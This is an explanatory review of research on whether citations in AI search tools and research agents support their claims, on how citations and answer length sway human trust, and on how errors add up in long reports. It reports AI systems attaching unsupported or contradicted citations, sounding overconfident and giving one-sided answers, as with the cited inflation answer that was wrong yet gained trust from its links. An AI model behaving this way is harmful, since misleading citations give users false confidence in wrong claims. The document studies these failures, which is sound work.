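### Matching every claim with every source

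A cited page can fail to support a claim even when another page in the report's source list supports it. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, therefore compares every statement in a report with every source the report lists. It records the results in two matrices, each with one row per statement and one column per source. A cell in the citation matrix C is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. A cell in the support matrix S is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

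Suppose the officer receives a tiny report with four relevant statements and four listed sources. The table shows both matrices at once.

| Statement | Council report | Newspaper | Consultant's blog | Ministry page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere abolished fares in January 2023 | cited, supports | cited, supports | – | – |
| Trips rose 31 percent in the first year | cited | supports | – | – |
| Car traffic fell by a fifth | – | – | cited | – |
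| Fares had covered a third of the cost of the buses | supports | – | – | supports |

The report makes 4 citations, and the table contains 5 cases of support. In 2 cells, a citation and support coincide. The main measures follow from these counts:

citation accuracy = sum of (C × S) ÷ sum of C = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

citation thoroughness = sum of (C × S) ÷ sum of S = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

unsupported statements = relevant statements with no 1 in their row of S ÷ all relevant statements = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

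uncited sources = sources with no 1 in their column of C ÷ all listed sources = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

Accuracy measures how often a link the officer clicks will support the sentence beside it. Thoroughness measures how much of the available support the report cites. An agent that attaches a single correct link to a long report scores 100 percent for accuracy but can score low for thoroughness. Another limit is that the second statement counts as supported because the newspaper supports it, even though the statement is false and its own citation is wrong.

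Two further measures apply only to questions about public debates. An answer counts as one-sided if it doesn't include statements on both sides. A one-sided answer also counts as overconfident if an AI judge gives its tone the highest score on a five-point confidence scale.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues entered 303 questions on the companies' public websites, 168 on debates and 135 contributed by experts in various fields. The results date from August 2025.

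| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research agents** | | | | |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| **Search tools** | | | | |
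| You.com | 68.3% | 30.8% | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| Bing | 65.8% | 23.1% | 48.7% | 29.5% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 31.6% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 39.8% | 47.0% | 90.4% | 70.7% |

(For Gemini's agent, the text of the paper gives a citation accuracy of 40.3 percent instead.)

The research agents cited somewhat more accurately than the search tools overall, but all of them except GPT-5's left a larger share of their statements unsupported. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's agent wrote about 30 statements per report with roughly 6 citations, of which 58 percent were accurate. That makes three or four accurate citations per report, yet hardly any of its relevant statements had support. Both figures could be right if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. GPT-5's agent scored exactly 87.5 percent on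 relevance, on thoroughness and on the share of its sources that were necessary, which leaves 12.5 percent. The column for unsupported statements is therefore best read as a rough guide.

On debate questions, the agents sounded less certain than the search tools of Perplexity and OpenAI, but more than half of their answers were still one-sided. Copilot's agent gave only one side in 95 percent of cases and never sounded fully confident, so its cautious tone was not a sign of balance. The questions encouraged one-sided answers (one asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels), so the measure partly reflects whether a system will challenge a question's premise.

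### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, published in November 2026, that one in nine claims lacks support in Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above its search results. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). They entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They then split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and had an AI judge compare each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

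The judge found that 11.0 percent of the claims lacked support. For 7.0 percent of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim. For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4 percent, the cited pages contradicted one another.

The same data could yield a higher or lower failure rate. The 89 percent of claims that passed include 4.4 percent that had only vague support. For example, the judge accepted a claim about what time the 2026 Oscars would end, based on a page about the 2025 ceremony and another about how long the ceremony usually lasts. If only explicit support counted, the failure rate would be 15.4 percent. However, Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3 percent. Weather searches also inflated the failure count because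 the forecasts had changed by the time the program fetched the pages.

The figure can't be applied to research reports, because a report has to combine many sources, while an overview contains about 13 claims and often answers a simple question about sport or entertainment. The figure may be a reasonable guide to how often cited pages support the claims in that easier task, under a lenient measure.

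### Whether the claim is true

All the rates so far concern links or support, not whether the claims are true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. Xu and colleagues came closest by also scoring the credibility of the cited websites. They found almost no correlation (0.045) between a website's credibility and its support for an overview's claims, so one can't be used to measure the other.

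Researchers can more easily test whether an answer is true when they already know the correct one. In an early test of AI search tools, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and URL of news articles from 200 excerpts. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review published the study in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

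The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. They rarely signaled uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer. It signaled uncertainty in only 15 responses, so at least 119 of its wrong answers gave no sign that they might be wrong. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free versions but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

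The team asked each question only once, and most people don't use these tools to identify excerpts. The tools have also changed a great deal since then. The test is still useful as an early demonstration that a search tool with a live web connection can fail to find something Google finds easily and give no sign of it. The test involved short answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens in long reports.

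### Why the rates differ so much

In audits of whether cited pages support the claims, failure rates range from 11 to 97.5 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

| Audit | What it counts | What it compares it with | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues (leading models) | Sentence and link | The linked page | 23–61% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, citation accuracy (agents) | Citation | The cited page | 21–50% |
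| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, unsupported statements (agents) | Relevant statement | Any listed source | 12.5–97.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claim | All cited pages together | 11% |

Counting whole answers makes the results look much worse than counting claims. In Google's overviews, 11 percent of claims lacked support, but 58 percent of overviews contained at least one such claim. The gap is wider for long reports. If each of a report's 100 claims independently has a 95 percent chance of being supported, the chance that all are supported is below 1 percent. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50 to 90 percent of *responses* were not fully supported, while about 30 percent of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. Xu and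 colleagues cite what appears to be the same result as 50 to 90 percent of *statements*.

If the report lists both the council's figures and the mistaken newspaper article, DeepTRACE counts the Eastmere sentence as supported because one supporting source is enough, but Xu and colleagues would count it as a failure because the sources conflict.

Studies also differ in how they treat pages that a program can't read. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues leave them out, which removes about 15 percent of the pages. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. Xu and colleagues keep whatever text is visible above a paywall, so a claim that rests on the hidden part may count as unsupported. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, sites blocked the program for between 7 and 17 percent of links, mostly at academic publishers. The choice of rule can therefore make an agent that cites a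 lot of research look better or worse than other agents.

All the support audits rely on AI judges, which vary in quality. The judge in the study of Google's overviews agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 claims and overrated the support for the other two. The DeepTRACE judge had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ratings on 100 support checks, which is too low for small differences between systems to be informative. The judges probably differ partly because a short fact about an awards ceremony is easier to verify than a statement from a research report.

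Reliability also varies by subject. After setting aside live information such as weather and school closings, Xu and colleagues found support for 95 percent of claims about health and 86 percent of claims about shopping. But not every system does well on health. In the second test by Rao and colleagues, 17 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health care and medicine were dead, compared with 4 percent in mathematics.

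The same model can also behave differently in a consumer product than through a developer interface. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent identical prompts to both. The consumer products gave 14.0 citations per response, and the developer interfaces gave 9.4. Almost all of the difference came from OpenAI's model, which searched the web for only half of the prompts through the developer interface. The Onweller figures come from a purpose-built agent, so they may not describe the deep research modes that the public uses.

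Finally, the models are of different ages, though newer ones don't always cite better. In the Onweller comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5 for support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Invented references do seem to be becoming less common. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that a bibliographic search couldn't find the titles of 55 percent of the models' references overall, compared with 35 percent for models first released in 2026. That test asked only for references, which is a different task from linking to pages that an agent has just read.

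The best results for newer models come from *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which asked models to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Claude Opus 5 gave a quote that passed an automatic check for 98 percent of its claims, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for all of them. The check confirms that the quoted words are genuine, but they may not support the claim. GPT-5.4 also reached 98 percent, but its citations supported their claims less than half the time in the Onweller comparison. None of the audits of research reports included Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they can't show whether near-perfect quoting comes with better support.

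## Do citations make people trust an answer, whether or not they are right?

People trust a short AI answer slightly more when it has citations. In the two experiments that tested this, trust rose by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale and 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. It is less clear whether bad citations raise trust as much as good ones, because two large sets of votes on pairs of AI answers gave different results. Visitors to a public website favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones, while researchers tended to vote against answers with bad citations.

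None of these four studies used reports from web-research agents. The answers ranged from three sentences to several paragraphs, so the results can only suggest how the transport officer would react to a long report with dozens of links.

### Zero, one or five citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions of their choice into a website, which passed them to GPT-4 and cut the replies to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were bracketed numerals that showed a web address only when someone moved the pointer over them. Among the people who saw citations, 110 got "valid" ones and 87 got random ones, which were addresses the website had found for other people's earlier questions.

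In this study, a "valid" citation linked to a real page that was probably on topic but may not have supported the claim. GPT-4 wrote the answer first, then the website searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top result or the top five. Nobody checked whether those pages supported the answer. The experiment therefore compares probably relevant pages with almost certainly irrelevant ones.

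Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. The groups also differed slightly in waiting time, because the website had to run a search before showing cited answers. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points below those with valid ones.

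In their abstract, Ding and colleagues add that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". If so, the mere look of a citation is enough. But their tables never compare all the answers that had random citations with all the answers that had none. A reader can estimate that gap in two ways:

from the regression: 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

from the averages: 0.405 − (0.56 × 0.268) = 0.255

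The first line is the gain from having citations minus the penalty for random ones. The second starts with the raw gap of 0.405 between all cited and all uncited answers. Of the people who saw citations, 56 percent saw valid ones, which raises the cited average about 0.15 above the average for random citations alone. Subtracting that 0.15 leaves 0.255. Both estimates are positive, but the smaller one could easily be due to chance. The adjustments for personal characteristics might explain the difference, though random assignment should have kept those adjustments small.

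All these numbers are also less certain than they look, because the published code treats the 3,040 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten ratings, so someone who rates everything a 9 counts as about ten separate pieces of evidence.

The paper's one direct comparison does not support the claim. Answers whose random citations people had hovered over received an average rating of 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. This group was small, and people who hover over citations may be more suspicious to begin with. Still, the result suggests that a random citation does little to raise an answer's rating once someone looks at it.

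The penalty for random citations is also puzzling, because participants hovered over the citations in fewer than one in ten cited answers. In the rest, valid and random citations looked identical. Even if every look at a random address had lowered the answer's rating by a full point, the average would have dropped by only about 0.1, not 0.27. People who caught a bad citation might have rated later answers lower too, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and didn't find one. The rest of the gap may reflect chance differences between the 87 people in one group and the 110 in the other.

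In the experiment, citations raised trust, but increasing the number from one to five had no detectable further effect. The results are weak evidence either that random citations raise trust or that readers penalize them. They also don't show whether 40 links in a research report would persuade the officer more than five would, since the answers were only three sentences long and had at most five citations.

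### The same text with and without links

Participants in that experiment all read different answers, because they asked different questions. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, avoided this by showing everyone the same text. They collected nine answers from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They recruited 4,927 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. One group of 814 read the answers without links, and another of 785 read them with clickable links. Other groups saw other variations.

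The trust score was the average of five ratings, each from 1 to 7, of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend.

| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links instead of no links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link instead of all valid links | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
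| A label saying that AI did not write the text | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Few past users found it helpful, instead of most | −0.213 | −0.286 |

An increase of 0.091 is equivalent to one reader in eleven moving up a full point and nobody else moving. The increase is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the main analysis suggests. That analysis puts the probability of such a result by chance below one in a thousand. As a check, Li and Aral randomly shuffled people between the groups 500 times and recalculated the effect each time. A gap at least as large as the real one appeared in 3 percent of the shuffles for trust and 4.4 percent for sharing.

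The researchers tested bad links in seven of the nine answers. Each person in the group with links saw three of the seven, chosen at random, with one link replaced in each. The replacement was a broken link in five of the answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. People trusted the altered answers almost exactly as much as the intact ones. The margin of error rules out a drop of much more than 0.05 points, which is good evidence that a single bad link did little harm to trust.

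Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are hallucinated or broken. This conclusion holds for answers in which most of the links are fine, since the other links in each altered answer still worked and led to sensible pages. The results don't show that people would trust an answer with only bad links.

That is also the more realistic situation for research reports, where most links lead to relevant pages. The Eastmere citation, which gets only the time period wrong, is harder to catch than either replacement in this experiment. If readers don't react to a dead link among a handful of citations, they probably won't react to the Eastmere error among dozens, although nobody in this study read anything that long.

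Links significantly raised trust in the answers about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and government policies against inflation. They had no significant effect on trust in the answers about gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, universal healthcare, vaccine schedules, or climate change. Some of this difference could be noise, because an effect this small is hard to detect one topic at a time. But a formal test found that the effect on trust varied between topics, though it found no such variation for sharing. The pattern has no obvious explanation. Readers already trusted the climate answer most, which may have left less room for links to raise trust, but they trusted the gun control answer least, and links had no significant effect there either.

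The inflation answer is the most worrying of the three, because it was wrong. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Readers could have spotted the mistake from the source's title, but links still raised trust in the answer. The vaccine answer also misreported its source, by limiting a booster recommendation to people aged 19 to 26, but links did not significantly change trust in it. Both errors were in Google's original answers and were not planted by the researchers, but two answers are too few to support a general conclusion.

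### Votes between two answers

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors typed a question, received answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. A vote is a less direct measure of trust than a rating, because someone may prefer an answer that is clearer or covers more without believing it any more than the other.

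To find out what the votes reward, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

If the two have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73 percent of the time. Researchers estimate the scores by fitting them to all the votes.

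The same formula can include features of the answers themselves:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(difference in strength + γ × difference in citations))

The coefficient γ measures how strongly citations are associated with winning after adjusting for each model's general strength. Without that adjustment, γ would also reflect the quality of good models that happen to cite a lot. Miroyan and colleagues put γ for the number of citations at 0.209. If two models are equally strong and one's answer is a full unit ahead in citations, that answer's predicted chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.209), or about 55 percent. A unit here is a normalized difference, not one extra citation.

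The team then tested whether it matters if a citation supports its claim. The test covers only about 800 conversations because the text of the cited pages was expensive to collect and analyze. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page cited for it, and labeled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal coefficients (0.285 and 0.273). The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

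In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. They began with 102 researchers, all graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave each an hour of training. The platform later opened to other users, and the analysis draws on 20,832 votes. For each question, a search system retrieved 30 passages from papers, and two models each wrote a long, cited answer from the same passages. To test citation quality, the team sampled 3,000 votes and had a language model label the citations.

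| Feature of the answer | Website visitors | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – |

(The percentages are the chance of beating an equally strong model when the answer is one unit ahead on that feature.)

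The researchers cared much less about the number of citations, and bad citations counted against an answer about as much as good ones counted for it. This is the best evidence in the four studies that some readers notice bad citations.

Neither set of votes shows what adding or removing a citation would do. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational and note that answers with more citations may also be more factual or more complete. This matters most for the coefficient on irrelevant citations. An answer that makes 20 claims will usually contain more supporting citations than one that makes 5, and more irrelevant ones too. If voters like thorough answers, both kinds of citation will appear to win votes even if nobody looks at either. Longer answers also won more often in both studies. Thoroughness is a weaker explanation for the researchers' negative coefficient, since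 it should raise that coefficient. But the coefficient may partly reflect other faults, because a model that misreports a paper has probably written a worse answer in ways that an expert can see without looking at the citation.

### Why the studies disagree about bad citations

Expertise is the obvious explanation. A doctoral student in ecology may know the paper an answer cites, or at least know that the paper couldn't have found what the answer claims. The transport officer can make similar judgments if she knows Eastmere's bus network, but not if she asks about a field that is new to her. A second expert also made the same choice as the first in 82 percent of the cases that Zhao and colleagues rechecked, whereas experts agreed with the website visitors in 68 percent of a sample without ties.

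Li and Aral's experiment offers some indirect support. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who didn't work in technology. Those groups apparently relied more on the presence of links, but this doesn't show whether they were worse at spotting bad ones. The effect of links didn't differ significantly between frequent and infrequent AI users.

But the researchers also had a different task. When someone asks for the research on a topic, the papers are part of the answer, so a wrong paper makes the answer wrong. A website visitor who wants help with a computer problem can judge the advice by trying it. In the votes Miroyan and colleagues collected, the number of citations mattered most for questions that called for analysis and had no significant effect for requests for practical guidance.

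*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a small study with 21 crowd workers, found a similar divide in participants' comments. Sources were often the deciding factor on factual questions, but some participants said they didn't care about sources on subjective ones.

The task may also explain why researchers were less impressed by the number of citations. Both answers they compared came from the same 30 passages, so a longer reference list didn't mean the model had done more research. On the public website, each model ran its own search, so users might reasonably have taken ten citations as a sign of more work than three.

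The findings differ partly because the studies used different measures. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked participants to rate one answer at a time. A voter who sees two answers side by side may notice that they describe a source differently, and a small doubt can decide the vote when the answers are otherwise close. The two analyses of votes also used different definitions of a bad citation. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so contradictions could account for much of their negative coefficient. The irrelevant citations on the public website included cases that are easy to miss, where the page was loosely related to the claim or the claim went slightly beyond the page.

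In the two experiments, the visibility of the fault probably matters more than any of this. Readers could see a random address in the first only by hovering over a numeral, and could discover a broken link in the second only by clicking it, so those who didn't check had no fault to react to. Faults were easier to notice in the scientific answers, which named authors and years in the text, so an expert could recognize a misplaced name without opening anything.

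Łajewska and Balog tested how people respond when an answer's fault is made obvious. Participants chose the more trustworthy of two answers, then chose again after seeing extra information. For some pairs, this was a list of passages supporting the better answer and a notice that the other had "no traceable origin". In 23 of 100 comparisons of this kind, people switched from the worse answer to the better one. When the better answer had links beside its statements and the notice said that nobody could reliably check the other answer, 27 of 100 switched. The notices came close to telling people which answer to pick, so these numbers don't predict how people respond to ordinary links. They do show that people may respond to a fault when it is pointed out, even if they would otherwise overlook it.

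Expertise and visibility are therefore the most plausible explanations, but nobody has separated them. Separating them would take an experiment in which experts and non-experts judge the same answers with the same bad citations. For research reports, visibility is more worrying. An expert may catch a misreported paper in one page on her own subject, but a report can run to many pages and cover several subjects, and some of its errors will resemble the Eastmere error.

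### Two accounts of why citations raise trust

Ding and colleagues draw on two theories. The first is social proof, which is associated with the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When people are unsure what to think or do, they look at what others think or do. On this account, a citation makes an answer seem more likely to be right because it suggests that someone else agrees.

Li and Aral tested social proof more directly, although not through citations. They showed one group a made-up percentage of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. People trusted the answer 0.213 points more when the percentage was high than when it was low. On average, showing a percentage hardly changed trust compared with showing none, so a high one must have raised trust by about 0.12 points if people saw high and low percentages equally often. That is close to the 0.091-point effect of links.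 This may mean that links also act as social proof, but different causes can have effects of the same size.

The second theory comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote about trust in the 1980s. On this view, trusting someone partly means no longer supervising them. A parent who trusts a babysitter doesn't phone every half hour. Ding and colleagues call this trust as anti-monitoring. A citation offers readers a way to supervise the answer, and the offer itself reassures them, much as a babysitter who says "call whenever you like" may get fewer calls. Readers check the citation only if they doubt the answer.

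In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, and the participants felt no need to check them.

The rating experiment also fits this account, since people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. Ding and colleagues describe this in the abstract as a decrease in trust when participants checked. But they didn't assign anyone to check, so we don't know whether the doubt or the checking came first. The result supports the theory only if readers who already doubted an answer were more likely to check its citations. Readers may instead have become doubtful after checking and finding an irrelevant address.

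In most of these studies, both accounts predict that a citation can raise trust without being opened, and that an unopened bad citation should raise it as much as an unopened good one. They differ on whether the number of citations matters. If each citation is an endorsement, more of them should be more convincing, but if a citation mainly offers a way to check, one may be enough. The result for one and five citations supports the second account, while the votes on the public website support the first, though those votes show only a correlation. In the rating experiment, trust rose even though participants saw only a numeral, with no author or publisher to endorse the answer. The chance to check might have reassured them, or they might have assumed that the numeral referred to a respectable source.

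If social proof explains why citations raise trust, an agent will keep gaining trust as it adds links, whatever they contain. If the explanation is anti-monitoring instead, most of the gain comes from the first few links, and readers' trust in the rest of the report depends on what they find if they check the links. No study has varied the number of citations in a long research report.

### Trust in true and false answers

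None of the four studies varied whether the answer was true. The participants who asked their own questions got replies from GPT-4, which nobody scored for accuracy. Everyone shown the Google answers saw the same nine, including the two with errors. In both sets of votes, the researchers recorded which answer won and whether its citations supported its claims, but not whether the claims were true.

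This leaves open whether the extra trust was a mistake. If cited answers are usually more accurate than uncited ones, it is reasonable to trust them a little more. The inflation answer shows that links can raise trust in a false answer, but one case can't show how often that happens or whether links raise trust in true answers more.

Other experiments have compared correct and incorrect answers. *When Should I Trust This?*, a study of accuracy labels for chatbots, summarizes one by Kim and colleagues. In that experiment, sources made people more confident, and checking the sources reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

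*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants judged the accuracy of claims a chatbot had made about a dataset. When claims came with citations rather than no explanation, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate.

Those citations had an advantage over web links. They opened a small window over the conversation showing the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim, so the evidence was quick to check. It was also nearly enough to settle whether the claim was right. If the calculation gives 12 percent and the chatbot has written 31, the claim is wrong. By contrast, the officer who follows a link to the Eastmere newspaper article will find "31 percent in the first year" in print and will probably trust the false sentence more.

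## Do people trust longer answers more?

In one experiment, people were more confident in a short AI answer when it came with a longer explanation, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The longest explanations were typically about 115 words. A web-research agent's report can run to 7,500 words, and no published experiment appears to have varied the length of such a report and measured what readers then believed.

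### The same answers with longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed 179 American adults answers from three language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o) answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few participants were experts in the exam subjects, and the researchers told the trivia group not to look anything up, so people mostly had to judge by the text.

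The models wrote each explanation in nine styles, combining three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest explanations, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Each question appeared in every style about equally often, so easier questions didn't get more of the long explanations.

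People's confidence in answers rose with each step up in explanation length. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be with and without a real difference. The factor was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short versus bare ones. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that confidence differed, not how much it differed. People were also less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure".

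However, the answers differed in more than length. Short explanations gave a reason, which bare answers lacked, so people may have responded to having any reason at all. Comparing long explanations with short ones isolates length better, but the models wrote the two separately, and some differed in quality. In one example about two colliding carts, the short "not sure" explanation ends by recommending a different option from the one it was supposed to explain, which is a sensible reason to trust it less at any length. Steyvers and colleagues also cite a study of peer reviews by Goldberg and colleagues, in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when they contained the same information.

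### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Extra confidence would be welcome if it went mainly to the right answers. Steyvers and colleagues checked this with two measures. The first, calibration error, compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by how confident the reader was, then finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right:

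calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × size of the gap)

The other measure is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the reader was more confident in the right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

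In the earlier example, two readers, Ana and Ben, read a report with 16 true claims and 4 false ones. Ana is 80 percent confident in every claim, so her calibration error is zero, but her AUC is 0.5 because ties count as half. Ben is 95 percent confident in each true claim and 20 percent confident in each false one, so his AUC is 1. His calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points, because all the claims he rated at 95 percent were true and all those he rated at 20 percent were false.

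If a longer version of the report made Ana 10 points more confident in everything, her calibration error would rise from 0 to 10 points and her AUC would stay at 0.5. In the experiment, confidence similarly rose with length, while the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

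This part of the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The level of certainty in each explanation had nothing to do with whether the answer was right, so it pushed people's confidence up or down at random and made discrimination harder at every length. Each participant also rated only about 13 answers of each length. But people did little better in a separate experiment, where 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations:

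| Model | Answers that were right | Readers' calibration error | Model's calibration error | Readers' AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

(The model's scores use the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw.)

On the exam questions, the readers' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. The researchers contributed to this by deliberately including many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85 percent right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63 percent in the set that participants saw, so people who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the low AUCs, since the models' own probabilities separated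 right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the same questions.

### Preferring a longer answer

Miroyan and colleagues collected votes from website visitors, and Zhao and colleagues collected votes mostly from researchers. Both sets of votes also show how strongly people prefer longer answers.

| Votes | Length coefficient | Chance of beating an equally strong model when one unit longer |
|---|---|---|
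| Website visitors, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Website visitors, factual look-ups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Researchers, questions about scientific literature | 0.141 | 54% |

(As with citations, a unit is a normalized difference.)

In both sets of votes, length had a larger coefficient than the number of citations. Length mattered less for factual look-ups, where answers averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis.

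As with citations, voting for an answer doesn't show that someone believes it more. The transport officer might choose the longer of two answers about free buses because it covers six cities instead of two, and still trust the shorter one more. People can also prefer answers that are worse in important ways. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared AI answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred answers were longer but tended to score lower on the criteria that matter most for safety.

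The votes also don't show whether people prefer length itself or the completeness that often comes with it. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving one of the top-ranked models and found that its answers explained the cited papers in more detail and often covered more points. The same problem affects scores for full research reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades reports against lists of specific criteria, found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 between length and score for the Gemini and ChatGPT agents. It attributes this to longer reports meeting more of the criteria, not to graders liking long text. Correlations of that size mean that length accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in scores.

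Separating the effect of length from the effect of content would take an experiment with three versions of an answer: a short one, a longer one that makes the same claims, and one of that same longer length that makes more claims. If both longer versions raised trust over the short one by the same amount, readers would be responding to length itself.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a preference for long explanations may also affect how models write. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, so this preference could lead a model to write long explanations whether or not its answers are likely to be right.

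### Errors in thousands of words

In the Steyvers experiment, the extra words all concerned one answer. In a research report, extra words usually bring extra claims, and each of them can be wrong. If a report makes n claims and each has a probability e of being false, then:

expected number of errors = n × e

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If 5 percent of claims are wrong, an answer with ten claims contains 0.5 errors on average and has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. With a hundred claims, the average rises to 5 errors and the chance of at least one rises to 99 percent.

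The second formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't make another more likely. Errors in real reports often aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a source may build later claims on the mistake. Suppose the hundred claims come in ten groups of ten, and each group is either entirely true or entirely false. The expected number of errors is still 5, but the chance of at least one falls to 40 percent, and the reports that do contain errors have more of them, 12.5 on average.

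Both formulas also use the same error rate for reports of any length. The rate may rise as reports grow, since Onweller and colleagues found that citations supported their claims less often when agents searched more. However, they measured whether the citations supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

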